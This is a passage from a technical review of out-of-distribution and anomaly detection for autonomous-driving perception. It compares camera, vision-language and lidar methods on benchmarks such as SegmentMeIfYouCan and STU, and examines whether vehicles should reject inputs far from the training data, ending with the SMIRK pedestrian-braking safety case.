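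Most of these scores fail to detect familiar objects in the wrong place. Ronecker and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with stop signs printed on billboards, trucks carrying traffic lights, and out-of-place objects such as robots. They divided each image into 256 patches, computed DINOv2 features and compared each patch with those from ordinary drives. This flagged 36% of the anomalous frames and 49% of the ordinary ones. Removing small isolated detections reduced the false alarm rate to 36%, the same as the hit rate. The hit rate for stop signs on billboards was 4%. The features reacted to anything visually new, including unusual buildings and patches of vegetation. Grouping patches into objects raised the hit rate to 44% and cut the false alarm rate to 17%.

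### Asking a vision-language model

Vision-language models take images and text and answer in words, so they might recognise that a stop sign on a billboard does not apply. Ronecker and colleagues tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o on the same frames. It flagged 33% of anomalous frames, with 3% false alarms. It did well on a robot or an elephant on the road but caught 12% of the stop signs.

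Later models still have this problem, at least without further training. *VLM-AutoDrive* (March 2026) reports that untuned models kept answering "Normal Driving" and had near-zero precision and recall for collisions. *SENSE-VAD* (2026) reports the opposite error. When asked about safety, the model answered "dangerous" for every frame, whether the traffic was abnormal or normal, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate were both 100%. Asking about the road users in view worked hardly better, as the model mentioned the relevant ones in 81.2% of abnormal frames and 79.5% of normal ones. Any test of such a monitor therefore needs to include normal frames as a control.

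Asking a vision-language model a more specific question may improve detection. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) first ask the model what the car should do, without showing it the outcome, and then compare the answer with what the car did. On 235 generated clips, this caught 77% of the anomalies, compared with 54% when the model judged the video in one step, but false alarms rose from 7% to 12%. Whether a clip is labelled an anomaly in this test depends on the car's behaviour, since a car can handle the same odd scene well or badly.

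A vision-language model that answers from a prompt alone does not compare a frame with the perception model's training data. It may correctly label a snowy street as normal even though the perception model was trained on Cityscapes, which contains no snow. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by asking such models which conditions of the operational design domain are present in an image. It tests four models without task-specific training. If the domain excludes snow, a system can act on the answer "snow" regardless of what the training set contained. The check covers only conditions written into the domain, so detecting a sofa on a dry road would require another method.

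## Methods that find unfamiliar objects within a frame

Frame-level scores can miss a lost object on the road because most of them average over the whole frame. In a Cityscapes image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, an object of 20 by 20 pixels covers only 400 of about 2.1 million pixels.

*Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014. To find unfamiliar objects such as debris within a frame, a monitor has to give each pixel, detected box or lidar point its own outlier score.

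Even an FPR95 of 1% means about 21,000 wrongly flagged pixels over a whole Cityscapes frame, about 50 times the area of the 400-pixel object. Benchmarks therefore also score detection by object. They join neighbouring flagged pixels into regions, match the regions to annotated objects and compute F1 = 2TP/(2TP+FP+FN), where TP is the number of objects found, FP the number of false regions and FN the number of objects missed. Mean F1 averages F1 over stricter and looser definitions of a match.

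*From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025) surveys camera segmentation methods and sorts them into four groups: those that compute scores at test time, those that train with outlier examples, those that use reconstruction, and those that use large pretrained models. The survey compares the groups on SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark with two test sets. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 street images with anomalies anywhere in the scene. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images with obstacles on the road, and methods are scored only on the road area.

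### Scores computed at test time

The simplest methods apply the softmax, ODIN or energy score to every pixel of a finished segmentation network. Another option is the largest logit. Logits run higher for some classes than for others, and Standardized Max Logits corrects for this:

s = −(max z − μ_c) / σ_c

Here c is the class the network predicts for the pixel, and μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the largest logit among training pixels with that prediction. Suppose the largest logit averages 12 for road pixels, with a standard deviation of 2, and 6 for pole pixels, with a standard deviation of 1. The network labels a sofa pixel as road with a logit of 8, and an ordinary pole pixel gets 6. The pole pixel would look more unusual on raw logits, but after standardising it scores 0 and the sofa pixel scores 2. The method then corrects the scores at borders between classes,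 where ordinary pixels also get low logits, and smooths the result.

On RoadAnomaly21, this lowered FPR95 to 40%, from 72% for the softmax score, but on RoadObstacle21 it raised FPR95 from 17% to 37%. At these rates, a flagged patch could justify slowing down, but hardly braking hard or swerving. A frame without flagged patches may still contain an unfamiliar object, because the network can be confident about objects absent from its training data.

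### Training with outlier examples

Outlier exposure adds unfamiliar objects to the training data. Researchers cut objects out of general photo collections such as ImageNet, paste them into Cityscapes frames and train the network to give the pasted pixels high outlier scores. The test objects should differ from the pasted ones, so researchers hope the network learns something general about what doesn't belong on a street.

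Retraining usually costs some accuracy on the known classes. Residual Pattern Learning (RPL) avoids this cost by freezing the segmentation network and attaching a small extra module to it. Write h(x) for the network's intermediate features, g for its next stage and k for its final classifier. The vehicle gets its ordinary labels from k(g(h(x))), as before. For the outlier map, RPL computes

k(g(h(x)) + r(h(x)))

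where r is the new module. Training on the pasted images teaches r to change little on ordinary pixels and to make the classifier uncertain on pasted ones. A second training objective pulls the features of ordinary pixels together across different surroundings and pushes those of outliers away from them. This should reduce false alarms when the car leaves the city for the countryside.

RPL's FPR95 was 7% on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.09% on RoadObstacle21, far lower than for the test-time scores. With so few false alarms, a vehicle could plan a path around a flagged region. However, Zhao and colleagues warn that the two outputs can conflict, for example when the outlier map flags a region that the label map marks as road. The planning software then needs a rule for which output to use. An alarm doesn't change the reliability of the labels in the rest of the frame, since the frozen network produces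 them either way.

Another weakness is that nobody knows how well the pasted examples represent what will turn up on a road. They also make outliers far more common in training than in driving, which can bias the network towards predicting them.

### Reconstruction from predicted labels

A 2019 method that Zhao and colleagues call DUIR rebuilds a frame from its predicted labels, rather than from a compressed code as an autoencoder does. A segmentation network first labels every pixel. A generator trained to turn label maps into street images then generates a new image from those labels alone. If the segmentation network labels a sofa as road, the generator puts road where the sofa stands. A comparison network then takes the original image, the generated image and the labels, and marks where the two images differ in content.

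The comparison network is necessary because a pixel-by-pixel difference would flag a red car that the generator had rendered in blue. The task is harder if the segmentation network labels the sofa as a car, because the generator then renders a car and the comparison network has to detect that one solid object has replaced another.

Reconstruction can reveal more about the rest of the frame than the other approaches do, because familiar things with the wrong label, such as pavement labelled as road, also produce a mismatch. SynthCP, a related method, uses the same kind of comparison to find both labelling errors and unfamiliar objects. The mismatch alone doesn't show which of the two has occurred, but distrusting the label is right in both cases.

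DUIR's mean F1 was only 13 on RoadAnomaly21 and 8 on RoadObstacle21. DaCUP, a later method that rebuilds only the road surface, reached 46 on RoadObstacle21, but it combines many modules. Interest in this group of methods has declined, according to the survey.

### Large pretrained models

Scores computed pixel by pixel often break an object into fragments, with half a sofa flagged and the other half labelled as road. A planner needs the outline of the whole object. Score-to-Mask (S2M) gets this from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network trained on 11 million images and over a billion outlined regions. SAM requires a prompt that indicates which object to outline, so S2M passes the score map of another detector, such as RPL, to a small network that draws a box around each suspicious object. SAM then outlines the object inside each box.

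An earlier method, UGainS, prompted SAM with single points from the score map, so a few noisy pixels could make it segment the wrong region. S2M uses boxes, which are less sensitive to such noise. It scored a mean F1 of 60 on RoadAnomaly21, compared with 30 for RPL. S2M still depends on the detector that produces the score map, because an obstacle that does not appear in the map gets no box.

The table gives the survey's figures for these methods and three others. EAM and UNO build on Mask2Former, a segmentation network that predicts whole regions instead of separate pixels, and both train on outlier examples. PixOOD uses frozen DINOv2 features and no outlier examples.

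| Method | RoadAnomaly21 FPR95 | RoadAnomaly21 mean F1 | RoadObstacle21 FPR95 | RoadObstacle21 mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 72.0 | 5.4 | 16.6 | 6.3 |
| Standardized Max Logits | 39.5 | 12.2 | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| RPL | 7.2 | 30.2 | 0.09 | 56.7 |
| DUIR | 25.9 | 12.5 | 4.7 | 8.4 |
| PixOOD | 54.3 | 19.8 | 0.3 | 50.8 |
| EAM | 4.1 | 60.9 | 0.5 | 75.6 |
| UNO | 2.0 | – | 0.2 | 77.7 |
| S2M | 1.0 | 60.4 | 0.02 | 65.0 |

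The pretrained models probably explain only part of the best results, because EAM, UNO and S2M were also trained on outlier examples. PixOOD, which was not, does well on obstacles but badly on RoadAnomaly21. The RoadAnomaly21 test set has only 100 images, so the half-point gap between EAM and S2M is too small to show which is better.

A clean mask lets the vehicle estimate where an unfamiliar object is and brake or steer around it without identifying it. The mask does not show whether snow has made the labels of nearby pixels wrong. But covariate shift can raise the anomaly scores of ordinary pixels, so flags scattered over the road, trees and buildings suggest unfamiliar conditions more than they suggest many unfamiliar objects.

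### Object detectors and the boxes they never draw

A segmentation network labels every pixel, so even an unfamiliar object such as a sofa gets some kind of score. An object detector outputs only a short list of boxes. During training it learns to treat everything without a label as background, so it may draw no box around the sofa.

Several methods work within this limit and score the boxes that the detector draws. They need unfamiliar examples for training, and some generate feature vectors instead of images. VOS fits a normal distribution to the box features of each known class, samples vectors from its low-probability region, and trains the detector to separate these from real ones. This works poorly if the features of a class don't fit a normal distribution well, because a vector far from the mean may then still be typical of the class.

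Normalizing-flow synthesis drops that assumption. It fits one flow, the type of model some frame-level monitors use, to the features of all known classes together. Running the flow backwards turns random noise into new feature vectors, and the flow also gives the likelihood of each. Developers can then train the detector with the improbable vectors as outliers. Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2024), reviewing these methods in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, say that these outliers have lower likelihood than those of VOS and are easier to separate from known objects.

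SAFE (sensitivity-aware features) uses the detector layers that react most strongly to unfamiliar inputs. Its developers found that these layers combine batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using statistics from training, with a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output. SAFE passes each training image through the detector twice, once unchanged and once with small adversarial changes, and trains a small classifier to tell the two sets of features apart. On the road, the classifier scores each box the detector produces. The finding about layers may apply only to cameras. When Kösel and colleagues took features from layers of this type in a lidar detector and used their own classifier, 56% of unfamiliar objects passed as known, compared with 37% when they used the detector's last feature layer.

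When a box has a high score, the vehicle can keep the object's position and discard its label, so the planner won't predict that a rubbish bin labelled "pedestrian" will walk. The score gives no information about objects without a box, so a frame in which every box looks familiar may still contain an unfamiliar object, such as a sofa, that the detector missed.

### Painting unusual objects into street scenes

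Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, train the detector to draw the missing boxes. Their method, SynOE-OD, creates the training images as follows:

1. ChatGPT lists objects that would be unusual in a street, including household items and animals.
2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, paints one of them into a real street image, either on free road or in place of a car or other known object.
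3. Grounding DINO searches for the painted object by name and draws a tight box around it.
4. If the generator has painted another car where it should have painted a penguin, the original pixels and label go back in. If Grounding DINO finds nothing, the box goes.

A standard detector then trains on these images with one extra class for everything unfamiliar. The nuImages version has 10,702 images, and 16% of their labelled objects are painted outliers. The checking step matters because Ilyas and colleagues found that performance depended more on accurate boxes and labels than on how many outliers there were or what they depicted. The step also limits the training outliers to objects that Grounding DINO can recognise.

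OoDIS, a benchmark that scores whole objects, covers RoadObstacle, RoadAnomaly and Fishyscapes. The table gives AP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which rewards tight boxes. The open-vocabulary baseline is a detector that searches for objects named in a prompt and was not trained on outliers.

| Method | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGainS | 8.1 | 11.7 | 15.6 |
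| Open-vocabulary detector | 48.5 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| SynOE-OD, DINO-DETR detector with Swin-L | 57.6 | 25.7 | 35.9 |
| SynOE-OD, Grounding DINO detector | 55.6 | 29.4 | 39.2 |

The detector that performs best on RoadObstacle is not the best on either of the other two sets. RoadAnomaly is the hardest of the three. Its web photographs have unusual viewpoints and crowded anomalies such as flocks of sheep, while the painted training images contain at most three outliers each.

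How many unfamiliar objects a method finds depends heavily on whether the detector puts boxes on them. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary detector, VOS and a smaller SynOE-OD model on the same real images. Of the 557 obstacles in RoadObstacle, the ordinary detector put some kind of box on 142, and VOS found 16. SynOE-OD found 474, with 471 false detections. Its accuracy on known objects was 40.6 mAP, compared with 42.2 for the ordinary detector.

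A planner can treat an "unknown" box much like a box around a car, using its position and size to track and avoid it. But about half of the unknown boxes are false, so making an emergency stop for each one would itself be dangerous, and the vehicle would need confirmation from later frames or another sensor. The absence of unknown boxes is better evidence of a clear road with this model than with VOS, although the model still missed 83 obstacles.

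### Unlabelled nuScenes classes and language embeddings

An object pasted into a photograph can look fairly convincing, but one pasted into a lidar scan is recognizable because it casts no shadow in the points behind it and reflects the laser differently from its surroundings. Kösel and colleagues therefore built their nuScenes OOD benchmark from real objects already in the recordings. The official nuScenes detection task ignores nine rare categories, such as debris, animals and strollers. The researchers treated these as OOD and removed every training scene that contained one. This cut the training data by about 35%, but the detector's accuracy fell only from 55.6 to 54.1 mAP.

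The validation set has 4,513 such objects. About 74% of them are in one category, "pushable-pullable", which includes carts and bins, so performance on that category largely determines the overall result. The benchmark also scores only detections within half a metre of a labelled object, so if the detector draws no box near a fallen branch, the score does not change.

Their own method makes outliers by stretching and squashing known objects. It scales each axis by a factor of either 0.1 to 0.5 or 1.5 to 3, so a truck might become a long, flat slab. A small classifier, which adds about 2 milliseconds per scan, learns to separate the features of distorted objects from those of ordinary ones.

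ALOOD, which Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2026) present in *ALOOD*, needs no outlier examples. It uses the text half of CLIP, which turns a sentence into a vector. During training, each known object gets a sentence such as "This object is a pedestrian", sometimes with its position, size and orientation. A small network learns to map the lidar features of the object to a vector v close to the vector of its sentence. At test time, the monitor compares v with one stored sentence vector t_i for each known class:

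s = −‖v‖ · max_i cos(v, t_i)

A stroller's vector v should point away from the vectors of all the known sentences and so get a high score. The length ‖v‖ helps because unfamiliar objects tend to produce different activations from known ones. The monitor works without a word for "stroller" and without running CLIP in the car.

The next table compares the methods on two versions of one detector, one that divides space into small blocks (voxels) and one that divides it into vertical columns (pillars). FPR95 here is the share of OOD objects accepted as known, the definition Yang and colleagues use. For AP, OOD objects are the positives.

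| Score | Voxel FPR95 | Voxel AP | Pillar FPR95 | Pillar AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 73.8 | 5.3 | 89.2 | 5.7 |
| Softmax | 44.6 | 13.7 | 46.0 | 19.3 |
| Stretched objects | 37.0 | 24.7 | 66.7 | 10.2 |
| ALOOD | 37.3 | 21.5 | 38.8 | 24.7 |

The stretched-object method scored slightly higher than the other methods on the detector its developers built it for, but lower than plain softmax on the other detector. ALOOD performed well on both, but it is unclear how much of that comes from language. Without the size and position of the box as an input, its AP on the voxel detector fell from 21.5 to 13.1, about the level of softmax, and no experiment replaced the sentences with ordinary learned class vectors.

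Even in the best result, the monitor classifies more than a third of the detected unfamiliar objects as known. When it flags one as unfamiliar, the vehicle has a box with a measured distance and can leave a wide margin around the object. Like the camera methods that score boxes, the monitor cannot flag objects the detector missed.

### Lidar points and the STU benchmark

A lidar segmentation network classifies every point, so it avoids the problem of missing boxes. Nekrasov and colleagues built the STU dataset to test this approach, with 70 annotated sequences containing objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. They found two of the sequences in ordinary traffic and staged the other 68 on quiet roads. The test set has 51 sequences.

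The first results were very poor. Of the original baselines, a deep ensemble, which measures disagreement among several networks, had the highest test average precision (AP), at 5.17%. Using the largest logit gave 0.95%. One reason is that the objects are tiny, typically with fewer than 50 points each, so chance-level AP is close to zero. In a scan of 100,000 points with one 50-point object, it is 0.05%. The baselines were also adapted from camera methods, and the networks often labelled the anomalies as known classes with high confidence.

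A third reason is class imbalance. Vegetation alone makes up more than a quarter of the points in SemanticKITTI, the main training set, while people account for less than 1%. A fixed score can therefore fail to separate rare objects from unfamiliar ones.

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, addressed the lack of examples by making outliers out of the road itself. They took a patch of road points, pulled it together towards the sensor and raised it, which leaves a compact lump with a plausible density of points. They also gave the network a second set of K outputs for outliers beside the K for known classes. With P as the sum of exp(logit) over the known outputs and N as the same sum over the outlier outputs, the score is

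ΔE = log(N / P)

This is the log-odds that the point is an outlier. It is zero when the evidence is balanced, so the developers don't have to tune separate energy margins for ordinary points and outliers.

Most of the same researchers went further in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026). They raise part of a road patch by up to 40 centimetres, following a smooth random pattern called Perlin noise, which gives irregular shapes. The score becomes

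s = w · log((P + N) / P)

where the logarithm equals log(1 + e^ΔE) and is never negative. The weight w, which is at least 1, comes from the "prior", a small learned table with one row per known class. The network compares each point's logits with this table and raises the score by an amount that depends on the pattern it finds, so the correction can differ between vegetation and people.

They report 61.31% AP on the STU test set, nearly 12 times the ensemble's 5.17%. Their comparison omits Relative Energy Learning, a method already claimed to have the best results on STU, so this gain is measured against the dataset's original baselines. Their tests on the validation set show which changes affected performance.

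| Version | Validation AP |
|---|---|
| Best original baseline (deep ensemble) | 6.9 |
| Trained on void points only | 2.1 |
| Void points and raised road, treated alike | 11.0 |
| Raised road only | 67.1 |
| Without the learned prior | 58.7 |
| Full method | 74.2 |

Void points belong to objects that the training set leaves out of its known classes, such as parking meters and bins. A network trained only on these points learns to find parking meters. Even without the prior, the method scores over eight times as high as the best baseline, so most of the improvement comes from the raised road patches.

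The full method does use void points, through a separate, milder loss with a target of 0.9 instead of 1. The lower target seems to matter little, since a target of 1 still gave 73.1. The form of the loss probably explains the difference.

Raised lumps of road resemble the objects that the STU team placed on roads, which may partly explain the success. On SemanticKITTI, where the outliers are mostly roadside structures and other objects, AP rose from the best earlier method's 61.7% to 70.1%. Li and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to the limited variety of outliers there.

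The new method's results are less impressive when measured on whole objects. It recovered 25.6% of the test objects with an IoU above 0.5, about the same as the largest-logit baseline's 26.1%. However, the published scores imply that it produced about 1.5 false objects for every true one, compared with about 90 for the baseline. The strict overlap requirement probably understates the method's practical value, since a vehicle can brake for a chair without knowing its exact outline.

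Lidar also directly measures the distance to each flagged point, so the vehicle can work out whether it has room to stop. STU scores only points within 50 metres, because the training labels end there. A car at 100 km/h covers that distance in 1.8 seconds, so the results are of little use for assessing motorway driving.

A good outlier score also does not guarantee good labels in the rest of the scan. With the new training, the average segmentation quality for known classes on STU barely changed, from 52.7 to 52.4, but the score for terrain rose from 31 to 65 and the score for road fell from 71 to 40.

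## The case for rejecting inputs far from the training data

Some safety engineers think a vehicle should use a perception model's output only when the input resembles the model's training data. If a frame, an object or a pixel lies too far from those data, a monitor should withhold the output. The vehicle should then take a fallback action, such as using another sensor, slowing down or handing control to a human driver.

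### The argument from missing evidence

Engineers normally test software against a written specification, but nobody can specify in pixels what a pedestrian is. Starting from this problem, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, consider it infeasible to guarantee a network's performance and look instead for measures that reduce the risk from its errors. Without a specification, the evidence for a network is its performance on recorded examples, and a high score on examples without snow doesn't show how well the network performs in snow.

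Ranjbar and colleagues cite estimates that proving the safety of an unsupervised vehicle through road driving alone would take hundreds of millions of kilometres. They propose instead to run a monitor beside the driving functions and make the vehicle's decisions more conservative when it meets something new. Henriksson (2023) goes further in his doctoral thesis, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, arguing that a weaker system with known limits is better than an excellent one that can fail unexpectedly.

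Measuring an input's distance from the training data is useful even when the network reports its confidence, because the network learned that confidence from the same data, and it can be wrong in the same places as the labels. For example, the Cityscapes networks were usually more certain about Indian streets than about their home dataset. Engineers at the car-parts supplier ZF proposed monitoring segmentation networks in use to catch this kind of silent failure, which *Defensive Perception* (Vogt, Buehler and Schutera, 2023) describes as domain shift that nobody notices.

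The argument also depends on how much worse an undetected error is than a needless slowdown. If it is 100 times worse, rejecting an output is worthwhile whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%. Far from the training data, nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance, so a cautious engineer assumes it is above 1%.

*Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (2026) applies the same asymmetry to systems that watch the driver instead of the road. Missing a high-risk driver state can be worse than abstaining and triggering a safety intervention. However, its monitor relies on confidence, disagreement between sensors and signal quality, so the paper supports abstaining in general more than abstaining based on distance from the training data.

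### Drawing a risk-coverage curve

Rejecting inputs discards some correct outputs along with the wrong ones. A risk-coverage curve shows what share of inputs a system must reject to reduce its error by a given amount.

*Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) traces the idea of a model that can abstain to work by Chow in 1957. It describes such a system as two functions, a model f that makes predictions and a selection function g that outputs 1 to accept a prediction or 0 to abstain. With an outlier score s and a threshold ε, g(x) is 1 when s(x) ≤ ε. For N test inputs,

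coverage(ε) = (number of inputs with s(x) ≤ ε) / N

risk(ε) = (sum of the losses on those inputs) / (number of those inputs)

The curve plots risk against coverage as ε varies, a form that *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). To draw it, engineers sort the test inputs from most ordinary to most unusual, then add them one at a time, each time computing the error on all the inputs added so far.

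Take ten frames, sorted this way, on which the model fails on the 4th, 8th and 10th.

| Frames accepted | Coverage | Errors among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% |

If a safety requirement allows 15% risk, the system can accept at most seven of the ten frames. *SIEVES* (2026), a study of abstention outside driving, calls this share coverage at risk. A perfect score would rank the three failures last, so the system could accept eight frames at 12.5% risk. A score unrelated to the errors would leave the risk at about 30% at any threshold.

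Risk can also go up when the threshold gets stricter. Reducing the accepted frames from seven to four removes three correct outputs and no wrong ones, so risk rises from 14% to 25%.

Researchers who compare several models this way should use the same target for all of them. Henriksson's early target for each classifier was its own original accuracy. This made better classifiers look worse, because they had more accuracy to recover and so had to reject more inputs. He later added a fixed target for all classifiers.

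In segmentation, each pixel counts as a separate input. Risk is 1 − IoU on the accepted pixels, and coverage is the share of labelled pixels that the system accepts. In one example from Henriksson's thesis, a network has to reach an IoU of 95% on its training images. It fails at full coverage but passes once the monitor cuts coverage to 62%. No threshold would meet a requirement of 98%, so the developers would have to train the network further, change the requirement or narrow the operational design domain.

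### Three Cityscapes networks on other roads

In a study presented in July 2023, Henriksson and colleagues applied this method to real street images, using three segmentation networks already trained on Cityscapes. One was PSPNet, from 2017. The other two were versions of DeepLab v3+, from 2018, one built on the small network MobileNet-v2 and the other on the larger ResNet101. Newer networks may perform better on unfamiliar streets.

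For every pixel, each network outputs a vector of 19 numbers, one per class. The researchers collected these vectors for up to a million correctly labelled training pixels per class, with at most 10,000 per class from any one image. They computed the mean and covariance matrix of each class's vectors, and scored each new pixel by the Mahalanobis distance from its output vector to the mean of the class the network predicted for it.

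They ran the networks on six evaluation sets, ranging from 362 images from Israel to about 49,000 from KITTI-360, a later and larger dataset from Karlsruhe. Their example safety requirement was at most 15% risk with at least 50% of pixels accepted.

Each cell in the table gives the IoU without rejection, the AUROC of the distance, and the coverage remaining at 15% risk. Within each set, the AUROC measures how well the distance separates correctly labelled pixels from errors.

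| Evaluation set | PSPNet | DeepLab, MobileNet | DeepLab, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 82.5% / 0.89 / 99.2% | 80.1% / 0.88 / 98.2% | 81.0% / 0.88 / 98.7% |
| KITTI-360 training | 74.4% / 0.77 / 94.6% | 71.7% / 0.73 / 62.2% | 76.1% / 0.80 / 98.3% |
| KITTI-360 validation | 72.8% / 0.76 / 86.2% | 70.9% / 0.72 / 46.4% | 74.7% / 0.79 / 93.5% |
| A2D2 | 59.4% / 0.64 / 0.27% | 52.8% / 0.61 / 0.01% | 68.8% / 0.69 / 42.7% |
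| BDD100K, United States | 46.9% / 0.63 / 0.08% | 47.6% / 0.61 / 0.06% | 57.5% / 0.73 / 0.61% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 45.1% / 0.61 / 0.16% | 42.0% / 0.54 / 0.01% | 57.3% / 0.69 / 0.07% |

All three networks met the requirement on Cityscapes, two met it on the KITTI-360 validation set, and none met it on A2D2 or BDD100K. The Cityscapes and KITTI-360 results are the best evidence for rejection. On KITTI-360 validation images, rejecting 6.5% of the pixels reduced the risk for the ResNet version of DeepLab from 25% to 15%. Rejecting so few pixels probably helped this much because mean IoU gives a rare class the same weight as the road, so removing a few errors from rare classes can raise the mean considerably.

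On BDD100K, rejection met the risk limit only by removing nearly everything. Even the best network kept less than 1% of the pixels, and accepting half of them would have meant a risk of 28.6%. Supporters can fairly argue that a network with an IoU of 45% is unfit to control a car on these roads, so the monitor was right to reject its output. But the distance also separated correct from incorrect predictions much less well on BDD100K, where errors were common, than on familiar streets, where they were rare. In the worst case the AUROC was 0.54, close to chance. Such a monitor can flag an unfamiliar scene but is little help in identifying the parts the network got right.

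The ranking of the networks also changed between datasets. PSPNet was the best on Cityscapes, but the ResNet version of DeepLab had the highest IoU and AUROC on every other dataset, so choosing a network by its Cityscapes score would have meant choosing a weaker one for the others.

### Thresholds, labels and a circular definition

To calculate coverage, Henriksson and colleagues set 60 thresholds between each image's smallest and largest distances, then averaged the results for each threshold position over the dataset. They chose this procedure to obtain the distance-based method's best performance, but they call it infeasible for online use, so a vehicle could not use these thresholds while driving.

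Setting the threshold relative to each image's own range also changes what the experiment tests. Suppose the pixels' distances run from 1 to 11 in an ordinary frame and from 21 to 31 in a snowy one. With a fixed threshold of 15, the monitor accepts all of the ordinary frame and none of the snowy one. With a threshold halfway along each image's range, it accepts the pixels below 6 in the ordinary frame and those below 26 in the snowy one. The study therefore measured how well distance ranks the pixels within an image and hardly tested whether a monitor should reject a whole frame for being unfamiliar. A fixed threshold could do worse, because nobody can tune it to each image, or better, because it could reject bad frames entirely.

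The drop in performance outside Cityscapes has several possible causes. Some BDD100K cameras do not point straight ahead. A2D2 divides some Cityscapes classes more finely, with a separate class for drivable cobblestones, for example. Henriksson and colleagues did not merge these labels, so a network could lose points for following the definitions it had learned. KITTI-360, where the networks scored highest outside Cityscapes, based its labels on those of Cityscapes. Labels can't explain the whole drop, because BDD100K's match the 19 Cityscapes classes and the networks still did poorly there. Henriksson and colleagues suggest retraining the networks on images from several datasets to make the comparison fairer.

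With PSPNet, risk sometimes rose as the threshold tightened, as in the ten-frame example. Henriksson and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, where the network is overconfident and the monitor removes its correct pixels before its errors. They suggest that a safety requirement could rule out such rises. This would be sensible, because engineers who saw too much risk in a test would normally tighten the threshold, which in these cases would increase the risk.

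The last difficulty is circularity. The study counts an evaluation set as in-distribution if some threshold lets the network meet the safety requirement on it. By this rule, the KITTI-360 validation images are in-distribution for two networks and out-of-distribution for the third, although all three were trained on the same Cityscapes images. A2D2 is out-of-distribution for the ResNet version of DeepLab, but would have been in-distribution if the allowed risk had been 15.24% instead of 15%. This rule is a reasonable way to decide where a network may operate, but it cannot provide evidence that networks fail because inputs are out-of-distribution, since it defines out-of-distribution by that failure.

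### Whether errors grow with distance

Rejecting inputs far from the training data makes sense only if perception networks are wrong more often on those inputs than on closer ones. Two studies tested this by comparing each frame's outlier score with the error of a separate perception network.

Ranjbar and colleagues used the subset of BDD100K that has both pixel labels and descriptions of the conditions. They trained their direction-based novelty score on 729 clear daytime images and also trained SegNet, an older segmentation network, to label street scenes. Test images with higher novelty scores generally had higher segmentation loss. The researchers give no correlation coefficient and report some spread, which they attribute to differences between the two networks. The test divided the data into day and night, so much of the trend could come from a gap between those two groups. In that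 case, the score can detect night but may not separate difficult night frames from easy ones.

When the same researchers trained the score on all of BDD100K, the frames it ranked as most unusual included blurred and misaligned images, obstructed views, road works and a crane. Most of these are good reasons for caution. The list also included a frame with cloud shapes rare in the dataset, but clouds should not affect how a network labels the road.

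In *Monitoring Perception Reliability in Autonomous Driving* (2021), Hell and colleagues compared three outlier scores with the error of a network that estimates depth from images, using scenes from the CARLA driving simulator. The scores were the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder, likelihood regret, and SSD, which learns features without labels and then measures distance among them. Reconstruction error did not separate familiar from unfamiliar data in every scenario. Likelihood regret and SSD did fairly well, and both were highly correlated with the depth error. That correlation supports rejection more directly than a detection score does, although it comes from simulated scenes and one perception task.

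Recent work has mostly compared detectors. *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) tested detectors on driving images altered by three weather effects and four kinds of adversarial attack. Distance-based detectors performed best overall, density-based ones were close behind, and reconstruction-based ones were less consistent. The benchmark measures how well and how fast a detector finds altered images, but not how many perception errors a vehicle would avoid by rejecting them.

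### A pedestrian braking system with a monitor

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the perception component of SMIRK, a demonstration system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. Its developers built SMIRK for a simulator and limited its operational design domain to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h.

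The system works in steps:

1. Radar finds an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds.
2. A standard object detector, YOLOv5, checks the camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder rebuilds the image. A reconstruction error above 0.004 marks the image as an outlier, and the system rejects the detection.
4. A set of simple rules checks that the detection is physically plausible.
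5. If the detection passes, the car brakes with full force.

The developers identified two hazards: the system might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for a "ghost", an object that is not a pedestrian. They judged a missed pedestrian more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake. A driver can do almost nothing about sudden unnecessary braking. They therefore used the autoencoder to prevent ghost braking, with simple shapes such as cones and pyramids as the outliers.

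| Test data | False detections within 80 m, without monitor | With monitor | Missed pedestrians within 50 m, without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test, 139,526 images | 444 | 13 | 173 | 193 |
| Independent verification, 208,884 images | 330 | 23 | 165 | 2,927 |

The detector alone exceeded the limit of one false detection per thousand images. With the monitor added, the system met every requirement in both tests. The monitor rejected all the shapes, and the car never braked for one. In 25 simulated runs with a pedestrian on a collision course, the car began to brake every time but hit the pedestrian in two runs, both of which started with the pedestrian no more than 20 metres away.

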